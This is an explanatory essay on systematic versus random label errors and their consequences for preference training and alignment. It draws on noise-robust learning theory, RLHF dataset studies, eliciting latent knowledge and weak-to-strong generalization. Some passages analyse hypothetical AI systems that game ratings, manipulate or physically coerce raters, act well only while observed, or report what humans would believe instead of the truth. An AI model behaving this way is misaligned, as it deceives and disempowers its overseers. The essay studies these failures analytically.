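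In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls starts from considered judgements, the ones people make when their moral sense is least likely to be distorted. He sets aside judgements made hesitantly, or by people who are upset, frightened or likely to gain from the answer. We then look for principles that would account for the remaining judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we can revise either one, and we keep adjusting them until they fit. Rawls calls this state reflective equilibrium. (Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, has proposed something similar for machines that learn norms.) The nurse may believe that equal need deserves equal treatment, and may notice that rewarding gratitude conflicts with this principle. If the nurse would then give up the judgement about the last dose, that judgement was wrong by a standard the nurse can recognise.

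Reflective equilibrium does not guarantee that the nurse would stop favouring grateful patients. Someone whose considered judgements all favour them might end up with a principle that does too, and two careful people may settle on different principles. Rawls offered reflective equilibrium as a way to justify moral views, and he left open what, if anything, makes them true. A realist can treat equilibrium as the best available evidence and still say that the nurse who reaches it is wrong. Someone who thinks there is no moral truth beyond such equilibria has to say that a nurse who reflected fully and still favoured grateful patients made no mistake.

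## Random and systematic errors in labels, and how far they can be corrected

Whether a patient is in pain does not depend on what a nurse thinks, so a nurse's pain labels can be wrong. Suppose a hospital ward has 1,000 patients, 800 expressive and 200 quiet, and later tests show that half of each group were in pain. Two nurses, Teacher A and Teacher B, label every patient. Teacher A judges every patient correctly but ticks the wrong box 10% of the time, at random. Teacher B's only errors are labeling 80 of the 100 quiet patients in pain as not in pain.

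A learner trains on each set of labels. Its measurements, such as heart rate and facial movement, are good enough to sort the patients into the four kinds below. It then gives every patient the most common label for their kind.

| Kind of patient | Number | Correct labels from Teacher A (expected) | Correct labels from Teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive, in pain | 400 | 360 | 400 |
| Expressive, not in pain | 400 | 360 | 400 |
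| Quiet, in pain | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Quiet, not in pain | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 920 |

Teacher A gets 10% of the labels wrong, but these mistakes are a minority in every row, so the learner makes no errors. Teacher B gets only 8% wrong, but mislabels 80 of the 100 quiet patients in pain. The learner follows the majority label and misses all 100, which gives it an error rate of 10%, higher than Teacher B's own.

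The overall share of wrong labels is thus a poor guide to how much harm they do. What matters here is whether mistakes form a majority within some kind of case that the learner can recognise. If Teacher B had missed 40 of the quiet patients in pain instead of 80, the mistake would have been just as systematic, and the learner would have made no errors. (A learner that copied the proportions, and ticked the box for a random fifth of these patients, would miss about 80 of them, as Teacher B does.)

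Extra labels from Teacher A also make the learner more accurate, while extra labels from Teacher B make it less accurate about quiet patients in pain. With one label from Teacher A for a given kind of patient, the learner is wrong about that kind 10% of the time. With three labels it is wrong 2.8% of the time, and with five, 0.9%. With Teacher B's labels for quiet patients in pain, the learner is wrong 80% of the time with one label, 90% with three and 94% with five.

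### Why random errors average out

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, worked out how many labels a learner needs when a teacher makes random errors. They imagine a customs official who is learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training the official searches every traveller, but sometimes overlooks a stash or blames a traveller for contraband that someone else hid in their luggage. Each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others.

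Suppose the official is choosing among *N* candidate rules, one of which is correct, and let *d* be the share of travellers about whom a given rule is wrong. The rule will disagree with a label if the rule is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. The chance of a disagreement is therefore

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$ and disagrees with the labels at rate $\eta$. If $\eta$ is below one half, a rule that is wrong about at least a share $\varepsilon$ of travellers disagrees with the labels at rate at least $\eta + \varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. The correct rule then has the lowest expected rate of disagreement, so the official can pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

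The gap between the correct rule and a bad one is $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$, and noise shrinks it. Telling apart two rates that differ by a small gap takes a number of observations proportional to one over the gap squared, much as it takes many tosses to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one. If the official accepts a probability $\delta$ of ending up with a bad rule, it is enough to have

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

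labels. The factor $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ is the price of the noise. It is about 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 25 when 40% are wrong, and 2,500 when 49% are wrong. With 1,000 candidate rules, a tolerance of 20% and a 2% risk of failure, the official needs about 900 travellers at 10% noise and about 14,400 at 40%. At 50% the labels contain no information. The official doesn't have to know $\eta$ in advance, because Angluin and Laird show how to estimate it from the sample, given only that it is below one half. They also show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, although efficient methods exist for some classes of rule.

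The argument depends on errors being independent of the case. The correct rule ("in pain") disagrees with 80 of Teacher B's 1,000 labels, or 8%. The rule "visibly in pain" disagrees only with the 20 ticks for quiet patients, or 2%. A learner that minimises disagreements will choose the second rule, and a bigger sample makes that choice more certain.

Angluin and Laird contrast their model with an earlier one in which an adversary chooses some of the examples and labels them to do the most damage. Michael Kearns and Ming Li had shown that for a very wide class of problems, no algorithm can succeed against such an adversary once the rate of bad examples reaches the error rate one is willing to accept. Teacher B means no harm, but an adversary who wanted this learner to neglect quiet patients would also concentrate the wrong labels on them, and would need only 51 wrong labels to succeed.

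A further worry was that neural networks can memorise their training data, including wrong labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, found that random errors did surprisingly little harm. They took MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and for each correctly labelled image added 100 with random labels. Only about 11 labels in every 101 were right, ten of them by chance. A network trained on this data still recognised 91% of digits in a correctly labelled test set. On a harder set of small photographs, with ten random labels for each correct one, accuracy was 85%.

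The networks needed more data as the noise rose. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Skewing the errors towards particular wrong digits made little difference until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. In all these tests, the wrong label could depend on which digit was in the image but not on anything else about the image. Rolnick and colleagues did not test errors such as misreading only the sevens with a crossbar, which would be closer to Teacher B's.

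Later theory supports their result under the same conditions. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, with enough data and every wrong label equally likely, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the probability of a wrong label is below $(K-1)/K$, where *K* is the number of classes. With two classes the limit is one half, as in Angluin and Laird's model. With ten it is 90%, just above the roughly 89% of labels that were wrong for the most heavily diluted digits. For other kinds of noise, Priebe and colleagues only conjecture that methods that use the noisy data will do better than methods that ignore it.

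### Correcting the loss and rating the annotators

Taking the majority label can fail even when errors are random, if they are mostly of one kind. Suppose a hurried nurse forgets to tick the "in pain" box for a random 60% of patients in pain, but never ticks it for patients who aren't. Most patients in pain then have a blank box, so a learner that takes the majority label would conclude that nobody is in pain.

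Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to repair this when the error rates are known. Write $y = +1$ for "in pain" and $y = -1$ for "not in pain". Let $\rho_{+1}$ be the probability that the teacher mislabels a patient in pain, and $\rho_{-1}$ the probability that the teacher mislabels one who is not. A learner normally trains by minimising a loss $\ell(t,y)$, the penalty for predicting *t* when the label is *y*. The corrected loss is

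$$\tilde{\ell}(t,y) = \frac{(1-\rho_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - \rho_{y}\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-\rho_{+1}-\rho_{-1}}.$$

Averaged over the teacher's random errors, the corrected loss equals the loss the learner would have had with the true labels. For the hurried nurse, $\rho_{+1} = 0.6$ and $\rho_{-1} = 0$. Let the ordinary loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If the learner predicts pain, the corrected loss is −1.5 when the box has a tick and 1 when it is blank. A patient in pain gets a tick 40% of the time, so the average is $0.4 \times (-1.5) + 0.6 \times 1 = 0$, as it should be for a correct prediction. If the learner predicts no pain, the corrected loss is 2.5 for a tick and 0 for a blank, which averages to 1. The learner therefore does better by predicting pain, even though most of these patients have a blank box. In an experiment on artificial data, Natarajan and colleagues' methods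 were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The same correction does not fix Teacher B's learner if the engineer uses one pair of error rates for the whole ward. Teacher B missed 80 of 500 patients in pain, so $\rho_{+1} = 0.16$. With these rates, the learner predicts pain for any kind of patient with ticks in more than 42% of cases, instead of the usual 50%. Quiet patients in pain have ticks in only 20% of cases, so the learner still misses them. If the engineer knows that Teacher B misses 80% of quiet patients in pain and gives quiet patients their own error rate, their threshold drops to 10% and the learner finds all 100 quiet patients in pain.

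So a systematic error can be corrected in principle if someone knows which cases it affects and how often. The labels alone don't provide this information, because Teacher B's charts would look the same if only 20 of those 100 quiet patients had been in pain and every label were right. Methods that estimate error rates from noisy labels usually assume that each class contains some cases so clear that their true label is certain. Here the obvious candidates would be the groaning patients, and an estimate based on them would put Teacher B's rate of missed pain at zero.

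If several people label the same cases, their disagreements provide more information. The classic method comes from Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm" (1979). It starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and repeatedly refines it.

1. Compare each annotator with the current guesses to estimate how often that annotator is wrong.
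2. Work out the probability of each possible true label again, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.

Suppose two nurses who are right 60% of the time say that a patient is in pain, while a third who is right 95% of the time says the patient is not. If the patient was equally likely to be in pain or not beforehand, and the nurses err independently, the odds of pain are $(0.6/0.4)^2 \times (0.05/0.95)$, or about 0.12 to 1. The third nurse's judgment outweighs the other two, and the probability that the patient is in pain is about 11%.

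Dawid and Skene's method works well for a careless or unskilled annotator but fails if the annotators share a mistake. Suppose three nurses judge pain by the same signs and so miss it in the same 80 quiet patients out of 1,000, while a fourth judges everyone correctly. Because the three always agree, the method rates them as perfect and gives the fourth, who disagrees with them 80 times, an error rate of 8%. The method assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Nurses who trained on the same ward violate this assumption, and adding more of them would strengthen the wrong conclusion.

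Finding a shared error requires evidence that does not depend on the same judgement. On the ward, a doctor could run an independent test on 100 patients chosen at random. The test would find about eight patients in pain whom Teacher B had missed, all of them quiet. The hospital could then test more quiet patients, estimate the error rate for that group, and use the corrected loss. This takes much less work than relabelling everybody, but it requires a test that is more accurate than the nurses' judgement.

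### Errors in preference data

For language models, the labels are mostly comparisons or ratings of answers. There is no objective test for helpfulness, but factual accuracy is easier to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in answers from several language models. The researchers had given the models hidden instructions to write in different styles, such as authoritatively or cautiously. They then checked a subset of the answers for errors themselves.

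| Style of the answers | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. These figures exclude refusals. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims, which may explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them.

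The crowdworkers' mistakes resemble Teacher B's because they recur in a recognisable kind of answer, and collecting several verdicts on each answer did not remove them. Inattention alone does not explain these mistakes. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers inserted answers to the wrong question, and people rated them below the genuine answer over 97% of the time. People also tended to mark these misplaced answers as factually wrong, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request, so a poor overall impression seems to have influenced their other judgements.

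The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, and they admit that their own verdicts are not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap for assertive answers is more than tenfold. The gap matters for training because people also gave assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (the correlation was 0.68), although the correlation alone does not show which caused which.

Checking facts by hand is slow, and many disputed comparisons aren't about facts. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead used a committee of eight reward models that scored well on a public benchmark. It compared their scores with the human choices in Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. In 7% of pairs, all eight models gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. In another 19%,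 only one to three models scored the human's choice higher. No more than three models agreed with the human in 39% of the pairs about harmlessness and 21% of those about helpfulness.

This shows that a quarter of the human labels are wrong only if we treat the committee as the standard of correctness. Reward models also learn from preference data, which comes from people or other AI systems. If a confident tone misleads those people or systems, all eight models may favour it. Their votes are eight separate pieces of evidence only to the extent that the models err independently. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may differ from true human preferences.

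The researchers collected some independent evidence by having three people relabel 160 of the pairs and give reasons. These annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both bad. Where the whole committee had opposed the original label, the new annotators often did too. In one such pair, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original labeller had preferred the suggestion to talk to the dog and let it explain what it needed. Of the cases where a majority of the new annotators also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mislabelling.

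A unanimous committee seems good at catching slips, but the committee's votes are much weaker evidence when its models disagree. In many of the harmlessness pairs, both answers were harmful and the labeller had been forced to choose. When the new annotators disagreed among themselves, the main causes were different thresholds for a good enough answer, different criteria, and questions of taste, such as where to travel.

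Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that the whole committee voted against, and removed the harmlessness pairs with low agreement. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of its comparisons with a model trained on the original data, but the judge was another language model, GPT-4o, and the test covered only 100 prompts. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose, from 72% to 83%, though each model was tested on the set that matched its training data, and the committee's votes had shaped the cleaned set. Both results measure agreement with other models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a careful person would recognise.

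*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined the same dataset using a reward model trained on its comparisons. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained on the dataset, agreed with the human labels in 57% of pairs. The trained model agreed in 74% and still gave the rejected answer the higher score in the other 26%. (This figure is close to Yeh and colleagues' total by coincidence, since it concerns one model and not a committee.) In 8% of pairs, the model agreed with the human label before training but disagreed afterwards.

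Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answers were helpful and harmless. It agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with that label both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The researchers suggest that the two models share an interpretation of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the human one.

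Three explanations seem possible. The reward model may have averaged out random slips, as the learner did with Teacher A, in which case the disagreement is a good sign. It may be unable to tell similar answers apart, and GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73% of pairs. Or the two models may have learned the same mistake from similar data. We can't tell which explanation is right from the percentages alone, and Revel and colleagues warn that using language models to assess the alignment of language models risks circular reasoning. Whether a more powerful model would reproduce its teachers' systematic errors is a separate question, and answering it requires experiments where the right answer is known.

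### Preference training that allows for wrong labels

Researchers have meanwhile built corrections for wrong labels into preference training itself. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapted Dawid and Skene's idea to language models. For each comparison, let *p* be the probability that the current model assigns to the teacher's choice being the better one, and let $\eta_k$ be the estimated reliability of annotator *k* (here $\eta$ is the chance of being right, not wrong). The probability that the label is correct is then

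$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

The model trains on the label with weight *w* and on the reversed label with weight $1-w$. The method then moves each annotator's estimated reliability towards the average *w* of their labels, and the cycle repeats. If an annotator is 90% reliable and the model gives both labels equal probability ($p = 0.5$), the annotator's label has a weight of 0.9. If the model instead gives a 95% probability that the label is wrong, the weight falls to 0.32, and the model trains mostly on the reversed label.

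Cao and colleagues added this to four existing training methods and usually improved them. With the language model Mistral-7B, adding it to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, raised the win rate on a standard benchmark from 28.5% to 35.5%. They also saw gains on a dataset with 227 human annotators. A simpler technique, which makes the model less confident in every label, did better in a few cases. When they added random errors to a dataset, the estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. However, the true ones came from GPT-4o's labels, and a language model also judged the benchmark.

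Their theoretical guarantee applies to a model whose predictions already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. This could happen on the ward if the learner had picked up from Teacher B that quiet patients are rarely in pain, and put the probability that a quiet patient is in pain at 5%. With the teacher's reliability at 0.9, each of the 20 correct ticks gets a weight of only 0.32. These ticks are the only labels that could have corrected the learner's belief, but the method would treat them as mistakes and train the learner mostly on their opposites.

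Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, change the loss instead of weighting the labels. A loss is symmetric if the penalty for a label and the penalty for its opposite always add up to the same constant, *C*. If a teacher reverses labels with probability $\eta$, the expected loss is

$$(1-\eta)\,\ell + \eta\,(C-\ell) = (1-2\eta)\,\ell + \eta C.$$

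Noise therefore shrinks the differences between good and bad predictions but keeps the predictions in the same order, provided that $\eta$ is below one half. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the resulting reward ranks answers correctly even with noisy labels, and that a correct ranking is enough to improve the policy. The factor $1-2\eta$ also appears in Angluin and Laird's analysis, which has the same limit on $\eta$. For quiet patients in pain, Teacher B's error rate is 0.8, so the factor is −0.6 and the order is reversed.

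Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, asked what such errors cost any possible method. In their model a system repeatedly offers a user two options, *a* and *a′*, with true values $\mu(a)$ and $\mu(a')$. The user picks *a* with probability

$$\sigma\big(\mu(a) - \mu(a') + c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns a difference in value into a probability and *c* is the user's misperception of that difference. The random part of the choice is harmless in the long run. Over *T* rounds it costs an amount that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so the cost per round shrinks towards zero. Misperception is different. There are cases in which every algorithm must lose an amount at least proportional to the total misperception over all rounds, even if the designer knows how large that total is.

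If the user keeps making the same misjudgement, that total can grow in proportion to *T*, and the average loss never disappears. If users instead learn from experience, and their misperception shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$, where *t* is the number of rounds so far, the total loss it causes grows no faster than the loss from ordinary random choice. Slower improvement leads to a larger loss. These are worst-case results, but they suggest that helping a teacher see better, as the white lines did for the evaluators of the robot hand, can reduce losses that a cleverer learner cannot.

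### Answers to another question, and answers without a preference

Some labels look like mistakes because the teacher was answering a different question from the one the engineer had in mind. Suppose a form asks whether a patient needs a painkiller, and the nurse correctly writes "no" for someone in pain who has refused all drugs. An engineer would be wrong to train a pain detector on these answers, because that "no" does not mean the patient is free of pain.

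Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, studied a common case of this. They asked some people whether an item had the features that a rule prohibits (a descriptive judgement) and others whether it broke the rule (a normative judgement). One rule concerned aggressive dogs in an apartment building. The descriptive judgements implied more violations than the normative ones. Both groups may have answered their own question correctly, but a system that learns from the descriptive labels and then enforces the rule will be harsher than people would be.

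The wording of a comparison can also be ambiguous. An evaluator who picks the better of two clips of a robot might be judging what happened in each, or what the robot is likely to achieve later. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which of its behaviours they preferred. One annotator may also take "helpful" to mean informative, and another to mean emotionally supportive. Dawid and Skene's method would count an annotator with a minority interpretation as unreliable, while a test that repeats questions would find nothing wrong, because the annotator applies the same interpretation every time. To find such differences, researchers have to ask people how they understood the question, or check whether groups who otherwise agree differ on particular items.

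People also answer questions they have no view on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research that found this, including cases where the same person gave nearly unrelated answers months apart. They looked for the same behavior in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One annotator saw the same reply to "Hello" on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The ratings average about 53, but the annotator probably had no settled opinion for that average to estimate.

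Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator gave an identical exchange ratings at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as having no underlying preference, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. In another 32%, they thought people had constructed a preference on the spot. For example, one annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be seen as balanced or evasive. They attributed 9% to confusion about the task. The sample is small and the classification rests on the researchers' reading of each case, but it shows that inconsistency has several causes. Averaging suits accidental errors, because there is a right answer for the average to approach. It is less clear what averaging achieves when someone's answer depends on which consideration comes to mind first.

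Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking example of a constructed preference may be an ordinary mistake. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a more technically worded request for much the same thing. The annotator may not have understood from the technical language that the second request was dangerous. If so, the annotator had a stable opinion about sabotaging reactors but misapplied it, and explaining the request would probably have changed the rating.

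Inconsistency in PluriHarms was also linked to lower harm ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. That doesn't necessarily make the remaining verdicts more accurate, because someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. People who rate near the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could account for part of the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

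## Whether a learner acquires the concept or the teacher's judgement of it

A learner trained on the nurse's charts could learn to detect pain or to predict what the nurse would write. The results are the same for most patients but differ for quiet patients in pain, and in those cases predicting the nurse fits the charts better.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks a problem of this kind could be deadly. His argument, item 20 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), has four premises.

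1. People who rate behaviour make systematic errors, which Yudkowsky calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too.
3. Training on ratings favours the best predictor of ratings.
4. A system that optimises hard for high ratings seeks out the cases in which the ratings are too high.

If all this is right, a powerful system trained on ratings will pursue whatever people overrate most, and Yudkowsky expects that to kill them.

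The first premise is hard to deny, because the crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers that contained the most. The second follows almost immediately if the learner can recognise the cases in which the errors occur. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

### How a slightly wrong reward could be fatal

Eli Tyre questioned the fourth premise in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Tyre asked why it would be catastrophic for the learned reward to be a little off in a predictable direction, since we would presumably lose some value in the places where it is wrong.

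Wentworth answered that an approximation is harmless as long as it is approximately right everywhere. A little algebra supports him. If the learned reward is never more than 1 point away from the true value of a plan, then the plan with the highest learned reward is at most 2 points worse than the best plan available. But suppose the learned reward is exactly right about 999,999 plans and overrates one worthless plan by 100 points. Its average error is tiny, and a system that searches through all million plans may still pick the worthless one. Wentworth thinks that human ratings are like this, with regions in which they are spectacularly wrong. (He allows that large errors can be harmless among plans that both the ratings and the true values put near the bottom, since an optimiser has no reason to go there.)

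Tyre was not sure that the trouble always comes from unfamiliar situations. At 20, Tyre had tried to maximise the number of pages read per day and drifted towards lighter books. Light books are familiar, but page count badly overstates their value, so the example fits the algebra even if it does not fit Wentworth's slogan that the problem is "about generalization, not approximation".

A commenter on the dialogue raised a statistical objection. Write the rating of a plan as $U = V + X$, where *V* is its true value and *X* is the raters' error, both measured from their averages. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, then the expected true value of a plan with rating *U* is

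$$\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,U,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of value and error. Even if the errors have nine times the variance of the values, a tenth of every extra rating point is real, and selecting harder for ratings keeps producing more value without limit. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that optimising an imperfect measure must always end badly. It depends heavily on independence, though, and another commenter rejected that assumption. With the robot hand, which won approval without holding the ball, the error was large because the true value was low.

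Later in the dialogue, Tyre wondered whether a trillion varied examples of happy people might be enough to teach happiness. The examples would not define the concept exactly, but they might settle every feature that matters, such as whether anyone is conscious. Wentworth partly agreed. He thinks an AI would probably form something like the human concept of happiness without any labels, and that an AI that aimed at that concept might turn out all right. But a system can have a concept without aiming at it. When happiness and high ratings conflict in training, aiming at high ratings earns more reward, so he expects training to produce an AI that aims at ratings. A powerful AI with that aim might lock its raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button for them.

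Tyre replied that raters would surely punish such behaviour during training. An AI that loses reward for stabbing, shooting and freezing people in simulations might learn to respect people's bodies in general. Wentworth answered that an AI with an accurate model of its training would leave the simulated raters alone only because the real raters would object. Once it could reach the real raters, the same reasoning would lead it to choose the suits. Tyre then suggested that an AI's motives might form early, before it understood how raters judged it, and persist afterwards.

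Neither could settle this by argument. Wentworth's story is about a system that plans with an explicit model of the world, while Tyre guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was closer to a pile of overlapping heuristics. Wentworth also pointed out that item 20 is about what happens *if* a system optimises hard for ratings. Training on labelled examples could still work well, because it might not produce that kind of system. The third premise therefore needs separate support.

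### The appeal to label noise

Zack Davis wrote up the dispute as a dialogue between two invented characters, an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist cites experiments by Rolnick and colleagues in which a network learned to recognize digits even when most of the labels were random, and asks why biased ratings would then lead to disaster rather than a small loss of accuracy.

The reply was that the noise in those labels was convenient, because the right label was always at least as common as any wrong one. When the right label and a wrong one were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Yudkowsky, however, is talking about cases in which most people would give the same wrong answer. Networks that withstand artificial noise have also had only limited success with the errors of real annotators. So the experiments with digits are weak evidence against item 20. They do count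 against the cruder claim that any describable pattern of mistakes spoils what a network learns, since a common wrong label did little damage when the right label was more common.

Davis had another argument, which I find harder to dismiss.

Language models get most of their abilities from predicting enormous amounts of human text, and training on ratings then changes them comparatively little. This training starts from a particular model, takes small steps and stops early, so it need not find the program that would earn the most reward of all, which might well be one that manipulates its raters. The pessimist's answer was that a model trained on internet text has already learned a great deal about people's mistakes, so starting from it might make raters' errors easier to learn. Both effects are plausible, and we cannot tell which is larger by argument alone.

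### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the two possible learners more exactly. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Another part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to judge. The worry is a complicated plan in which a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the footage still shows it. The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, or it could not have predicted the footage.

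A reporter could work in either of these ways:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. The predictor might store what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The translator finds the point where the diamond is, checks which description covers it, and reports that the diamond has gone.
- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that the diamond is safe.

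If people never make a mistake in training, the two reporters give the same answers there and fit the labels equally well. If people make even one, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. On the ward, the direct translator would report pain, while the human simulator would report the nurse's opinion. The third premise is therefore correct about fit to the data. Training can produce the direct translator only if something other than fit favours it, such as a preference for simpler reporters.

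It is not obvious which reporter is simpler. The simulator needs a model of how people draw conclusions, and the translator needs a mapping from the predictor's concepts to ours. That mapping is short for the diamond but could be enormous for a predictor with much stranger concepts, while the model of human reasoning would stay the same size. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, lists cases where the simulator is much simpler and faster among the unresolved counterexamples. It also describes a reporter that translates none of the predictor's internal state and uses it only as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

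Christiano suggested in 2015 that whether a learner acquires the concept or the teacher's judgement of it depends on how simplicity is measured. A search for short programs would tend to find a system that reasons about the person, while a search for small circuits would tend to find one that understands the world much as the person does. This is presumably because a short program can describe a long simulation, whereas a circuit needs extra parts for every step.

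The research group EleutherAI puts the contest in Bayesian terms: the data favour the teacher's heuristics, but the learner may start with a strong preference for the truth. Teacher B's charts show how quickly data can overcome such a preference. If the learner treats the charts that disagree with each rule (8% for "in pain", 2% for "visibly in pain") as random slips, each chart shifts the logarithm of the odds towards "visibly in pain" by an average of

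$$H(0.08) - H(0.02) \approx 0.279 - 0.098 = 0.181,$$

where $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. A learner that began by thinking "in pain" a million times more probable would be undecided after about 76 charts. Neural networks do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation suggests that a learner might acquire the concept first and the teacher's errors later.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

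Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training a large language model on a small model's answers. The small model stood in for people who supervise an AI more capable than themselves. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could check whether the large model had learned the task itself or the small model's mistakes.

They first trained the small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples. They trained the large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

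$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap, but only about 25% with the smallest supervisor. On chess puzzles, students trained by the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. On the task closest to value learning, predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT's answers, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

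The students did copy mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they shared some errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, a student often improved and then got worse within the first pass through the training data, which is the order the Bayesian calculation suggests. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

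It is less clear how much of the remaining error the student copied from its supervisor. One participant in the debate over Davis's dialogue estimated from the published graphs that the supervisor was right about 60% of the time. The student disagreed with it in about 10% of those cases, and agreed with it in about 70% of the cases where it was wrong. The student was therefore wrong alone 6% of the time and wrong together with its supervisor 28% of the time, so copying seemed to be the main problem. Another participant correctly objected that two models can fail on the same hard questions without either copying the other. The ceiling model is the better comparison, because it shows which mistakes the large model would make even with perfect labels.

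Burns and colleagues got better results by adding a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. In the hardest pairing on the language benchmarks, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It helped much less when the two models were close in size, and sometimes it made results worse. The method also relies on the student's first guess being better than the label, so a learner that had already absorbed the nurse's view of quiet patients would only become more confident in it.

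The most informative experiments for Yudkowsky's argument are in an appendix. The researchers made sets of labels that were equally accurate but had different kinds of error. Students largely overcame random errors but quickly picked up errors that were easy to describe, such as a wrong label on all the longest questions. In another test, the researchers made the supervisor's verdict trivial to copy by adding it to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

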